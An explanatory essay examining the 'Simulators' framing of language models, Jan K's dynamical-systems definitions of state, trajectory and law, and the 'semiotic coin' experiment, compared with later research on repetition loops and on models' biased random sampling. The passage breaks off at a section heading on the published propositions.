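*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (ryan_greenblatt, February 2023) proposes dropping the word "simulator" and asking what a model would predict for the next token. One of the two problems is that "simulation" suggests a single world unfolding, while a model's probabilities cover many. The post gives the example of a news story that begins with someone seeing the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. A few quick samples suggested that one OpenAI model assigned about a 90 percent probability to the story being from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. But the model presumably could not predict which of the paper's writers wrote it or when it appeared.

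For example, suppose the prompt "The letter was" could come from only three kinds of document, and that the model weights them as in the table (the numbers are invented).

| Kind of document | Weight after "The letter was" | Chance of " from" | Chance of " blank" | Weight after " blank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love story | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Police report | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
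| Grammar exercise | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Weighted average | | 0.67 | 0.24 | |

The averages are the probabilities from runs A and B. No single kind of document gives " from" a 67 percent chance, so the figure doesn't describe any one simulated world. Once the program draws " blank", the police report becomes the most likely source, but the other two are still possible. Even a model that solved the Schrödinger equation would have to average over possible worlds in the same way.

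A commenter under *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* had always taken "simulation" to mean simulating a distribution over worlds that narrows as the text supplies more information. ryan_greenblatt agreed that this was the correct interpretation of janus's essay, but still objected that people don't normally use the word like that, and apologised for making "such a narrow pedantic point". The exchange settles most of the dispute about the essay's meaning, but not whether the word misleads new readers.

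The other problem is that a model can predict very well and still generate implausible text. Suppose we add a marker that never occurs in real documents to a model's vocabulary. The model gives the marker a 1 percent chance at every step and, once it has appeared, repeats it forever. Training scores a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower scores are better. Lowering all the other probabilities by 1 percent raises this score by only about 0.01 per token (the post prints 0.101, which is a slip). Yet the probability that a generated text of 1,000 tokens contains the marker is 0.99996. Developers could also train the model to do anything else after the marker without changing its score on real text.

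janus had written that training on prediction gives models an incentive to produce simulations "indistinguishable" from the training texts. ryan_greenblatt's example shows how weak this incentive can be for an imperfect model, and every real model is imperfect. It doesn't defeat the comparison with physics, though. janus also noted that someone who has guessed the wrong laws can still run simulations, which will systematically diverge from reality. The altered model is a simulator with a bad law.

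Other researchers disagreed mainly about whether "simulator" or "predictor" is less misleading. evhub, whose sequence *Conditioning Predictive Models* used "predictor" for similar reasons, called the difference terminological. LawrenceC preferred "simulator" because it separates the model from its characters, while "predictor" leads people to ask whether GPT is an agent that wants to minimise its prediction errors. LawrenceC blamed any confusion with real physics on the essay's vocabulary, counting 47 uses of "physics", of which only the first few make clear that the word is a metaphor.

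Charlie Steiner suggested treating the text itself as what evolves. ryan_greenblatt replied that this gives the theory no interesting structure, because any process is Markov, meaning that only the present state affects what comes next, if its state includes its entire history. Steiner mostly agreed. He said the interesting structure has to come from the training data, and that characters don't exist purely in the text, so anyone who talks about simulacra is bringing in something else. This concedes a lot, because it means the formal comparison with a law of motion doesn't by itself account for the part of janus's theory that people found most useful.

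### "Can act as" and "is"

The mathematician who complained about the errors in Jan K's post accepted that "GPT can act as a simulator" but thought "GPT is a simulator" was false. Many texts don't describe a situation that evolves over time. Novels jump between characters and into flashbacks, and a film on television stops for advertisements. A defender can say that GPT simulates the author instead, but then it's hard to say where the simulation should stop. The second half of a book might be gloomier because its author lost a job and became depressed, and predicting that change would seem to require simulating the author's whole world.

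The mathematician's main reason for doubt was an example in which GPT is telling a story about a princess in a blue dress and the user suddenly calls the dress red. If GPT were simulating the princess's world, the dress would have a colour and the user's sentence would contradict it, yet GPT has to continue anyway. The example counts only against the stronger reading, on which the network keeps track of a world. It is compatible with describing GPT as a predictor, since people misremember dresses, change clothes and make mistakes in stories, and each possibility has some probability. It is also compatible with Steiner's version, in which GPT continues a text, not a world.

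People easily slip into reading such descriptions as claims about what happens inside the network. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes GPT as simulating a character by "deciding on the fly how the character would answer", which sounds like an internal process that produces the answer. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) closes a series of posts that speculated about where in a network tool-like, agent-like or simulator-like operation might show up.

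Habryka, another LessWrong writer, thought the essay's "core thesis" was wrong, largely because of what it seemed to imply about models' internal workings. A reply to *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a 2024 post that claimed nobody had disagreed with janus, cites this criticism along with Turner's. Turner praised the essay for noticing what earlier speculation had missed, but thought that talk of "simulating stuff" can give a false sense of understanding. Habryka pointed out that AlphaZero also steps from state to state, and asked what calling such a system a simulator helps anyone predict. Steiner answered that AlphaZero can't take the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and continue in his style, because its training rewards strong moves and not faithful ones. This difference is real, but it comes from training language models on prediction, so the word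 "predictor" describes it too. Steiner conceded that thinking about simulators is no more accurate than thinking about next-token prediction, but defended it as a shorthand that lets people think larger thoughts at once.

In the plain probabilistic description, GPT is just a function from texts to probabilities for the next token. A program that looked up the last two words in a table of counts would also fit this description. Someone who means "simulator" literally has to predict that the network also contains a representation of the situation, such as where the brother is and whether anyone has opened his letter, and that this representation changes as the story goes on. A researcher who altered the representation without changing the text should see the continuation change to match.

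A literal simulation should also have characteristic weaknesses. A 12-hour clock that shows three will show three again after 240 hours. A system that steps through the hours needs 240 steps to work this out, while one that has learned a shortcut only needs to check that 240 is a multiple of 12. GPT does the same amount of calculation for every token, so if it worked by stepping, its accuracy should fall as the number of hours grows, even when a shortcut would make the questions equally easy.

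Habryka's own example is a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to compute from a piece of text but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a document gives the hash first and the original text after it. The person who made the document started with the text and computed the hash from it, so a model simulating those steps in the order of the words would have to reverse the hash. A model that reduces its errors on such a document must be doing something other than re-enacting how the person wrote it.

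We can rule out the literal quantum reading without an experiment, because sampling only adds probabilities and leaves nothing to interfere. Jan K's group needed something much weaker than either reading. A short rule that predicted how a prompt's continuations would behave from a few of the prompt's measurable features, including for prompts nobody had tried, would deserve to be called a law even if nothing inside the network resembled a simulation.

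## How does the theory define state, trajectory and law?

Stating such a law requires defining what changes at each step and what governs the change. Jan K did this in the January 2023 post with five definitions modelled on dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change over time under a fixed rule. The definitions describe the same loop that produced runs A and B. Most are uncontroversial, but readers disagreed sharply with the use of the word "state".

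### The definitions, with a three-token example

The alphabet T is the model's set of tokens, and N is the number of tokens in T. (T does not mean temperature here.) For example, a hypothetical model that keeps a weather diary using only three tokens has T = {sun, rain, snow} and N = 3.

A trajectory s̄ = (s_1, …, s_M) is a sequence of tokens, including the prompt. The context length L is the largest number of tokens the model can take as input. T* is the set of all trajectories of at most L tokens, including the empty trajectory ∅. If the diary model has L = 3, then T* contains 40 trajectories: the empty one, 3 of one token, 9 of two and 27 of three.

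The transition rule θ is the law. It takes a trajectory and returns a probability for every token in the alphabet:

θ: T* → ΔT

ΔT stands for all the ways of dividing a total probability of one among the tokens. For GPT, θ is the network followed by softmax. Suppose the diary model favours whatever weather has been common so far:

θ(s̄)(s) = (1 + number of times s occurs in s̄) / (3 + length of s̄)

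When the text is empty, each token then has a probability of 1/3, and after "sun" the probability of another "sun" is 1/2. Jan K calls θ a "random function", which is a slip, because the same text always gets the same probabilities.

Chance enters with the sampling procedure φ, which picks the next token, φ(s̄), from those to which θ gives a probability above zero. The evolution operator ψ then appends this token to the text, so ψ(s̄) = s̄φ(s̄). One application of ψ is one full turn of the loop, and ψ^(n) is n turns. Here are three turns from an empty page, with random numbers choosing the tokens as in runs A and B:

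| Trajectory s̄ | θ(s̄) for sun, rain, snow | Random number | φ(s̄) | ψ(s̄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.20 | sun | sun |
| sun | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.60 | rain | sun rain |
| sun rain | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 0.70 | rain | sun rain rain |

The fifth definition gives the probability of a sequence as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

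P[s̄] = P(s_1) × P(s_2 | s_1) × … × P(s_M | s_1, …, s_(M−1))

The diary "sun rain rain" therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/4 × 2/5, or 1/30. The probability that the third day is rainy is the sum of the probabilities of all nine diaries that end in "rain", which is 1/3.

The product formula assumes that φ draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, but the definition of φ also allows greedy sampling, which always takes the most likely token. With greedy sampling, the diary model would follow "sun" with "sun" every time, although the formula gives this a probability of 1/2. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching new words to language models, avoids the mismatch by assuming that the probabilities already include the effects of temperature and of discarding unlikely tokens. The same convention would work for θ.

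Jan K's definitions also don't cover what happens when the context window is full. The diary model's window is full after three days, and applying ψ again produces a text of four tokens, which is not in T*. Yet the two propositions in the post concern sequences that grow without limit. Real programs drop the oldest token, and *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) includes this step in its definitions as a "shift map" that appends the new token and removes the oldest.

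### Counting GPT-2's contexts

Jan K's figure of 10^4814 for GPT-2 is 50,257 to the power of 1,024, the number of ways to fill its context window. The base-10 logarithm of 50,257 is about 4.7012, and 1,024 times this is about 4,814. Including the shorter contexts would raise the total by 0.002 percent.

The estimate shows that θ can't work like a lookup table filled in from the training data. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with GPT-3, which trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens but has to supply about 10^9632 next-token probabilities. Almost every long text GPT-3 receives is new to it, so it has to predict from similarities to its training texts.

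The estimate doesn't measure how complicated GPT-2's behaviour is, because a program with the same vocabulary and window that ignored its input and always wrote "the" would have just as many contexts. The estimate is also a poor measure of how much language GPT-2 can handle, because nearly all of these contexts are gibberish. Jan K notes that only a small part are grammatical, such as "The hair eats the bagel", and that a different but overlapping part are meaningful, such as "Gimme dem cheezburg".

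Pethkar and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the number of meaningful contexts. If b tokens can sensibly come next at a typical point in a text, a window of K tokens has roughly N × b^(K−1) meaningful contexts. With b = 10, which is only a guess, GPT-2 would have about 10^1028 of them. That is far too many to list, but a tiny fraction of the 10^4814 possible contexts. Jan K claims that the share of contexts on which a model predicts well grows faster than the model's training data, but gives no evidence.

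### One token or the whole text?

In the estimate, Jan K calls each full context a "possible state". In the definitions, however, a state is a single token and a trajectory is a sequence of states, so GPT-2 would have only 50,257 states.

A footnote describes the transition rule as "by definition Markovian", meaning that only the present state affects what comes next. This is correct if "state" means the whole trajectory, because θ takes the whole trajectory as its input. If the state is a single token, as Jan K defines it, the rule is Markovian only for a model that ignores everything before the last token. The diary model doesn't ignore earlier tokens. Its probability of more rain is 2/5 after "sun rain" but 3/5 after "rain rain", though both texts end in the same token.

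Several readers wanted to define the state as the text. One proposed using "trajectory" for the list of growing texts, which for the diary would be ∅, "sun", "sun rain" and "sun rain rain". These definitions match standard usage in dynamical systems theory. Zekri and colleagues prove that any autoregressive model, meaning one that generates text token by token from what came before, is a Markov chain if the context is the state, whatever kind of network it uses.

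A growing text never returns to an earlier state, because every step makes it longer. Much of dynamical systems theory, including the Poincaré recurrence theorem that Jan K hoped to carry over, is about systems that return to an earlier state or close to it. Those results don't apply to a growing text.

Once the window is full, the program drops the oldest token at each step, so states can recur. If the diary model's window contains "sun sun sun", there is a 2/3 probability that the next token is "sun", which leaves the window unchanged.

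| Choice of state | Number of states for GPT-2 | Fixes the odds of the next token? | Can recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 50,257 | No | Yes |
| Whole text, growing without limit | Unlimited | Yes | No |
| Text in the window | About 10^4814 | Yes | Only when the window is full |

Zekri and colleagues also prove that once a model's window is full, the prompt's influence eventually fades, and in the long run each possible window appears with a fixed frequency whatever the starting text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* explains that this kind of result depends on every window being reachable from every other. Softmax ensures this by giving every token some probability, but the condition may fail if a program discards unlikely tokens.

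To test how quickly the starting text stops affecting a model's output, Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny GPT-like model on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones, in which each digit depended on the three before it. At temperature 1, the starting digits stopped affecting the output after about 300 steps, and at temperature 2 after about 30. At temperature 0.2, they still affected it after a million steps.

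The guarantee has no practical use for a large model. The speed it guarantees depends on the probability of the least likely way to replace one full window with another. GPT-3 has about 10^9628 full windows, so this probability can be at most 1 in 10^9628. A rough calculation from Zekri and colleagues' formula shows that the guarantee gives no useful bound within any number of steps a computer could run.

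### Jan K's reply

Jan K defended the token as the state by comparing language models to equations of motion. In a first-order system, the equation relates a quantity x to its rate of change, so the present value of x determines what happens next. In a second-order system, the equation also includes the acceleration, so the future depends on both x and what Jan K calls the "direction from which we entered it". Jan K would still call x alone the state. Similarly, a language model's state would be its latest token, and the earlier tokens would show how the model got there.

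The comparison supports the critics. A thrown ball is a second-order system, and a photograph of it in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Physicists therefore include the ball's velocity in its state and call its position alone its configuration. Jan K's count of the universe's possible states also includes velocities. In GPT-2, up to 1,023 earlier tokens correspond to velocity, so the model's full state is the whole context.

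The other defence was that using a token as the state makes the mathematics easier. A commenter thought the opposite, because the process is then not Markov, which makes it hard to analyse. The choice makes little difference to the post's proofs, which condition every probability on the whole history. Using tokens as states does help with token bridges, which are sequences with a given first and last token. Many sequences lead from "cat" to "dog", so one can ask which is the most likely. If whole texts are the states, only one path leads from "sun" to "sun rain rain", so there are no alternatives to compare.

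Jan K therefore had a good reason to want a property that different texts can share, but it doesn't have to be the state. A physicist can ask how likely a gas molecule is to cross from the left half of a box to the right without claiming that "left half" is the molecule's state. A text's last token or its meaning can be used in the same way. Jan K represents meaning with a separate map from text to vectors.

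Treating tokens as states can also be a deliberate approximation. Pethkar and colleagues use it to work out how many examples a model needs to learn a new word. They acknowledge that the assumption "does not hold" in practice and extend their argument to models whose states are whole contexts.

### Text as the rendering of a hidden state

The mathematician who had complained about the errors in the post saw a deeper problem than whether the state should be a token or a text. If a model simulates a situation, a single word is too small to describe it, just as a pixel is too small to describe a frame of a film. The amount of text needed also varies. For a series of coin tosses, the latest result is enough. For the digits of pi, the latest digit might be a 1, which is both the second and the fourth digit, so one needs the whole sequence to know what comes next. If the writer then switches to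 the digits of e, only the part after the switch matters. The whole text covers all these cases, though it often contains more than is needed.

A further objection also applies to treating the whole text as the state. Someone telling a story about a princess may imagine her in a blue dress without mentioning its colour. The words are then at best a "rendering of a state", and the state includes the colour. The mathematician accepted that the text, including the user's contributions, arguably determines the simulator's internal state, but thought that treating the two as the same would lead to errors in reasoning.

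This concession matters a great deal for GPT, which works out its internal representations from the text. A human storyteller can remember that a dress is blue even if the story never mentions its colour, but GPT has no separate memory in which to keep that detail. The mathematician's final suggestion therefore describes GPT as keeping a set of possible states, which shrinks as the text adds details, like the set of possible objects in the game of twenty questions.

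The seminar group had made much the same point in a footnote to the post, comparing it to "lazy rendering", in which a program draws things only when they are needed. In generated text, sampling often settles a character's past and intentions only when they come up, whereas a real person's exist before anyone asks about them.

The diary model can also be read this way. Suppose the climate gives each kind of weather a fixed but unknown probability every day, and the model starts by treating all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely. The rule above then gives the best possible prediction. The hidden state is the climate, and each day's weather makes some climates more plausible and others less. The order of the days doesn't matter, so "sun rain rain" and "rain sun rain" lead to the same predictions.

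Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, investigated whether networks keep track of hidden states like this. One of their examples is a source that writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats these three steps forever. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign probability 2/3 to it being the fixed 1 and 1/3 to it being the random digit. If a 0 comes next, the source is equally likely to be about to write the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. If another 0 follows, the reader knows that the source is about to write the fixed 1. The reader's probabilities for which of the three steps the source is at are called a belief state.

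For the main experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network used in GPT, on text from a more complicated source with three hidden states. They plotted the ideal reader's belief states as points in a triangle, where they form a fractal, and found nearly the same shape in the network's internal activations. When they shuffled the belief states among the texts, the shape disappeared, which suggests that the analysis had not created it. With another source, some belief states gave the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones. The network still represented them differently, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

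These results support the mathematician's last suggestion, but only for small networks and artificial sources whose hidden states the researchers knew. They don't show that GPT keeps probabilities for the colour of a princess's dress. They do suggest that a belief state is a better candidate for the state than either a token or the whole text. A belief state determines the odds of everything that follows, and many different texts can lead to the same one. However, nobody can list the hidden states behind ordinary language.

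Even where the text contains the whole state, a reader may misunderstand it. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that the reasoning recent models write out before answering doesn't faithfully explain how they reach their answers. They propose treating this text as the stored state of a computation, which later steps use, rather than as a description of that computation.

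The definitions also have no symbol for a simulacrum. Jan K says only that a particular trajectory instantiates it. A commenter objected that the same character can appear in many trajectories, each giving only a partial picture of it.

### What the notation adds

Zekri and colleagues write a language model as f: V*_K → Δ(V), a function from texts of up to K tokens to probabilities for the next token. This is Jan K's θ in different notation. The product formula is the ordinary chain rule of probability. Drawing each symbol according to the ones before it is also an old idea. One commenter pointed out that Claude Shannon's 1948 paper founding information theory already contains something like it.

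The notation adds separate symbols for the network's probabilities (θ), the random choice (φ) and the complete step (ψ), which descriptions of language models often distinguish only in prose. This makes it easy to write down questions about where a prompt leads after many steps, which is useful because the seminar group wanted to study long stretches of text. For example, P(ψ^(100)(s̄) ends in " 0") is the probability that the hundredth new token is " 0".

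But the definitions make no predictions about language models, since the diary model fits them as well as GPT does. Finding a law in the group's sense requires measuring what a trained model's θ does. The group published one such measurement, on a model that could write only " 0" and " 1".

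## What did the coin-flip experiment measure?

The group called its two-token model a semiotic coin. Jan K ran the experiment on ada, the smallest GPT-3 model that OpenAI then offered to developers, and counted " 0" as tails and " 1" as heads. The coin favoured tails, and its flips depended on earlier ones. After a few identical flips in a row, it tended to keep repeating the same side.

### How the coin works

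Jan K set the probability of every token to zero except " 0" and " 1", which include a leading space because each is a single token for ada in that form. The two remaining probabilities must then be scaled up to add to one. For example, if the model originally gave " 0" 3 percent and " 1" 2 percent (invented numbers), the coin would land on " 0" 60 percent of the time and " 1" 40 percent. Each result is added to the text, as usual.

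The coin would behave the same way if the model had originally given the two digits 60 and 40 percent. The experiment therefore describes how ada would continue a text if it could write only those two digits, which may be far from what it would normally write.

Jan K plotted two quantities against sequence length. The first was the chance that a sequence ends in " 0" or in " 1". The chance of ending in " 0" is the combined probability of four sequences for three flips (000, 010, 100 and 110) and of 524,288 sequences for 20 flips. The second was the probability of the single most likely sequence with a given ending.

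With a fair coin, a sequence is equally likely to end on either side, and every sequence of n flips has a probability of 1/2^n. ada's sequences ended in " 0" much more often than in " 1", and the probability of its most likely sequence fell much more slowly than 1/2^n as the sequences got longer. Among sequences that ended in " 0", the most likely one was all zeros. Jan K explains that once the model has produced the same token four or five times, it gives the next repetition a probability close to 1, so each extra flip barely lowers the sequence's probability.

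The post describes these results in words and gives the lengths and probabilities only in its graphs. The text also omits the prompt, which is a more serious gap because the model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text. After "Here are ten flips of a fair coin:", a mixture of zeros and ones is likely. A bare string of digits might instead come from a computer file, where long stretches of zeros are common. " 0" may also be more frequent than " 1" in the training data. In that case, the bias towards "tails" has nothing to do with coins, because "tails" is only Jan K's name for that digit.

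According to a footnote, the graphs come from ada, "but the same principle applies to other models". The post contains no data for any other model.

### A coin that reinforces itself

A simple rule reproduces the locking. Suppose that after k zeros in a row, the chance of another zero is (k+1)/(k+2). The first flip is then fair, the chance of a second zero is 2/3, the chance of a third is 3/4, and so on. This is the weather diary's rule with two tokens instead of three. The probability of n zeros in a row is

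1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Ten zeros in a row have a probability of 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin. The table adds a coin that always has a 75 percent chance of landing on zero, whatever came before.

| Zeros in a row | Self-reinforcing coin | Coin fixed at 75 percent | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
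| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.000001 |

The fixed coin also gives long runs a much higher probability than the fair coin does, although its flips are independent. A slow fall in the probability of the most likely sequence is therefore not enough to show that earlier flips matter. The difference between the fixed coin and the self-reinforcing coin is clearer over longer runs. The probability of a run falls by a quarter with every flip of the fixed coin, while for the self-reinforcing coin it falls by half with the first flip but by only a twentieth with the nineteenth. Jan K's observation that the chance of another " 0" rises during a run is better evidence that the flips are dependent.

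The self-reinforcing coin also has no bias. Its first flip is fair and it is as likely to lock on to ones as zeros, so half of its sequences end in zero at every length. ada's preference for " 0" is a separate effect. We can add it by starting the coin as if it had already landed on zero once, which changes the chance of another zero to (k+2)/(k+3). Two thirds of its sequences then end in zero, and the probability of ten zeros in a row is 1/6.

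In this biased version, the two most likely ten-flip sequences that end in a one are ten ones and nine zeros followed by a one. Each has a probability of 1/66, about 16 times that of any ten-flip sequence from a fair coin. A slowly falling curve for sequences that end in " 1" could therefore come from runs of ones or from runs of zeros with a one on the last flip. The post names the most likely sequence only for " 0".

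The toy rule gives the best possible prediction for a coin of unknown bias, just as the diary's rule does for an unknown climate. After ten zeros, an ideal observer should assign the next zero a probability of 11/12. Repetition is a mistake only if the coin is known to be fair. So ada's locking may be a sensible inference about what kind of text it is continuing, similar to the belief states that Shai and colleagues found in small networks.

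### Repetition loops before the coin

Researchers had already observed locking. When a program always picks the most likely token, the text often ends in one sentence repeated until the program reaches its length limit. A 2020 paper by Holtzman and colleagues described cases in which each repetition makes the next more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*, about half a year before the seminar's post.

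They trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then repeated each test sequence 100 times and recorded the probability that the model gave to each token in each repetition. The sequences were 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of randomly chosen tokens. After a single repetition, more than 90 percent of the tokens had become more probable than the first time. With further repetitions, the probabilities kept rising almost without interruption and then levelled off. This happened even with the random strings, though the probabilities rose faster and further for sentences that were more probable at the start.

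Xu and colleagues called this the self-reinforcement effect. It can't simply reflect how often people repeat sentences, because only about 0.02 percent of the sentences in their Wikipedia data repeated the one before. The researchers suggest the model has learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier in the text.

An earlier theoretical account treated a language model as a process in which only the last token matters. Such a process can loop, but its probabilities stay the same from one round to the next. A model can grow more confident with each round only if it uses the earlier text, which is another reason not to treat a single token as the model's state.

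The toy coin's chance of another zero approaches 1, whereas the measured probabilities stopped rising at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 95 percent, for example, each additional zero in a long run would multiply its probability by 0.95, so the probability of the run would eventually approach zero. Consistent with this, Jan K writes in a footnote that even fairly weak models usually have some chance of breaking out of a loop.

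The method behind the semiotic coin also makes locking look stronger than it is in ordinary text. Suppose that during a loop the model gives another " 0" a probability of 90 percent, " 1" 1 percent, and everything else 9 percent. Text generated in the usual way has a 10 percent chance of leaving the loop at each step. Once the experimenter removes the other tokens, only " 1" can end the loop, and the probability of another " 0" rises to almost 99 percent. Removing other tokens can only increase the share of the repeated one. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) reports that random sampling also makes loops less severe than always taking the most likely token.

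### The closest later experiment

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, used nearly the same method on newer open models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. They gave each model 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", kept only the probabilities of heads and tails, and rescaled them so they added up to one.

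Every model favoured heads. The base models generally gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent, even when the prompt stated a different bias for the coin. This only appears to be the opposite of Jan K's result, since ada was choosing between digits and these models were choosing between words. Gupta and colleagues also tested a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found that size made little difference to the bias.

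Gupta and colleagues point out that the method of rescaling matters. Some earlier work applied softmax to the probabilities themselves, which turns the invented 3 and 2 percent from before into about 50.2 and 49.8 percent, so a clearly biased coin looks fair. They instead divided each probability by the total, which gives 60 and 40 percent.

They then put earlier flips into the prompt. As few as three flips brought the models' predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, though a gap remained after 100. To see how the models weighed the evidence, the researchers used sequences in which the first 50 flips came from a coin with a 75 percent chance of heads and the next 50 from one with a 25 percent chance. The models adapted to the change faster than an observer who counts all flips equally. Their predictions best matched those of an observer who gradually forgets, multiplying the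 weight of all earlier evidence by a number γ each time a new flip arrives, where a γ of 1 means no forgetting. The best fit was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests.

Forgetting makes a self-reinforcing coin settle on one side faster, because the observer's initial uncertainty fades while new zeros keep arriving. If we start with no preference and put these values into the formula, the chance of another zero after five in a row is 86 percent with no forgetting, 89 percent with the base model's γ and 99 percent with the instruction-tuned model's. Gupta and colleagues did not measure such runs, but these calculated chances closely fit Jan K's "four or five".

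Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models generally forget faster. But their table has only three pairs of models, and in the Mistral pair the instruction-tuned version forgets more slowly (0.91 against 0.69).

### Asking a chat model for random flips

Both experiments had a model continue a text. People usually ask an assistant for coin flips instead, and the results are then quite different.

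Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to simulate a weighted coin with a stated chance of tails (*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, 2023). They collected 200 sequences of 50 flips for each of 13 stated chances between 5 and 95 percent. GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, roughly matched the stated chance but produced fewer long runs than a real coin would. This resembles the gambler's fallacy, the human tendency to think a streak of heads makes tails more likely. When the stated chance was exactly 50 percent, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models mostly alternated between heads and tails.

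Other models did worse. The older text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were heavily biased whatever the prompt specified. When the stated chance of tails was above one half, most sequences from gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, ended up repeating tails, much like the semiotic coin.

In the same study, Bigelow and colleagues also gave a later GPT-3.5 model prompts that repeated a pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, more and more times. With little context its predictions looked random, but beyond a certain length it switched abruptly to continuing the pattern with near certainty. This is the locking that Jan K described, with a longer repeating unit. The toy coin doesn't reproduce the abrupt switch, because its confidence grows smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model in effect selects one explanation of the sequence at a time, whereas an ideal observer would average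 over several.

*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) tested six chat-trained models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. When asked for 20 flips, the models started with heads in over 94 percent of sequences, compared with about 80 percent for people. A fair coin changes sides 3.5 times on average in eight flips, but most of the models changed sides about five times, even at high temperatures. They almost never produced three heads in a row. GPT-3.5 was again an exception, with a wider range of run lengths, including some long runs.

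The format of the answer can reverse this tendency. Llama 3 changed sides on 65 percent of flips when the prompt asked for letters separated by spaces, but on only 38 percent when it asked for a single string such as HTHT. A fair coin would change sides on 50 percent. A model's apparent bias therefore depends partly on the output format, and the semiotic coin experiment used only one format.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg also found very few coin flips in collections of web text. Most sequences of H and T came from computer code and similar material, where another H followed an H 62 to 81 percent of the time. A model that continued such text would tend to repeat H, so the tendency of chat-trained models to alternate between H and T probably comes from a more general notion of what random sequences look like. Ada may have behaved differently from an assistant asked for random flips because it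 was only continuing digits.

### Single choices by newer models

When researchers ask for each flip in a separate conversation, the model has no earlier flips to reinforce, and only its bias remains. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random coin flip 200 times and got heads 85 percent of the time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of cases.

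They also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a target of 50 percent each. The base version of Llama 3.1 missed an even split by 5 percentage points, not much more than chance would produce in 200 flips, while its instruction-tuned version missed by 41. For Mistral the gap grew from 11 to 34 points, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 gave the same answer every time. With OLMo-2, whose developers have released every training stage, the average error across five kinds of random choice grew from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after three successive stages of further training.

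Gupta and colleagues found a clear preference for heads in the base version of Llama 3.1, among other models. The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because they used different prompts, and Jang and colleagues counted answers while Gupta and colleagues read off probabilities. But the results suggest that a single prompt doesn't reliably show a base model's bias, which makes the missing prompt in Jan K's experiment more of a problem.

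Studies of random numbers found a similar pattern. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were much closer to an even spread than those of four versions with further training, which tended to answer 7. When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the base model repeated numbers about as often as true random draws would, while the others most often repeated none. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 usable pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and in every pair the instruction-tuned version was further from an even spread.

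Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as simulating a coin that lands on one side 70 percent of the time, and concluded that they struggle. Reasoning before answering doesn't give a model a random number generator. In a reasoning trace reproduced in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro has to pick a random digit and writes, "Let's pretend the random number is 7."

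### Which findings apply to other models

Jan K's claim that the principle applies to other models is most accurate for the bias. Researchers have found a preference for one outcome in nearly every model they have tested, and chat training usually makes it stronger. The preferred side depends on the prompt and on the words or digits that stand for the two sides. Nobody has shown that models in general prefer " 0".

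Flips were bound to depend on earlier flips, as in any text from a language model, but the direction of this dependence varies. ada became more likely to repeat a side after a run, and the loops that Xu and colleagues measured grew in the same way. Chat-trained models asked for random flips mostly do the opposite and switch sides too often. They can still start repeating a clear pattern that is already in their context, as the GPT-3.5 experiments showed. A law that predicts a sixth identical flip after five would therefore work for some prompts and fail for others, even with the same model.

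The least familiar part of the post was the curve for the probability of the most likely sequence, which Jan K then uses to support the second proposition. The later studies of coin flips measured bias, run lengths and alternation, but none reported that curve for another model.

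## Are the two published propositions true?

The first proposition is true in the version Jan K published in February 2023, but it amounts to little more than the fact that any particular long text is improbable. The second is false even after the correction, and a fair coin is a counterexample.

### Token bridges and non-degeneracy

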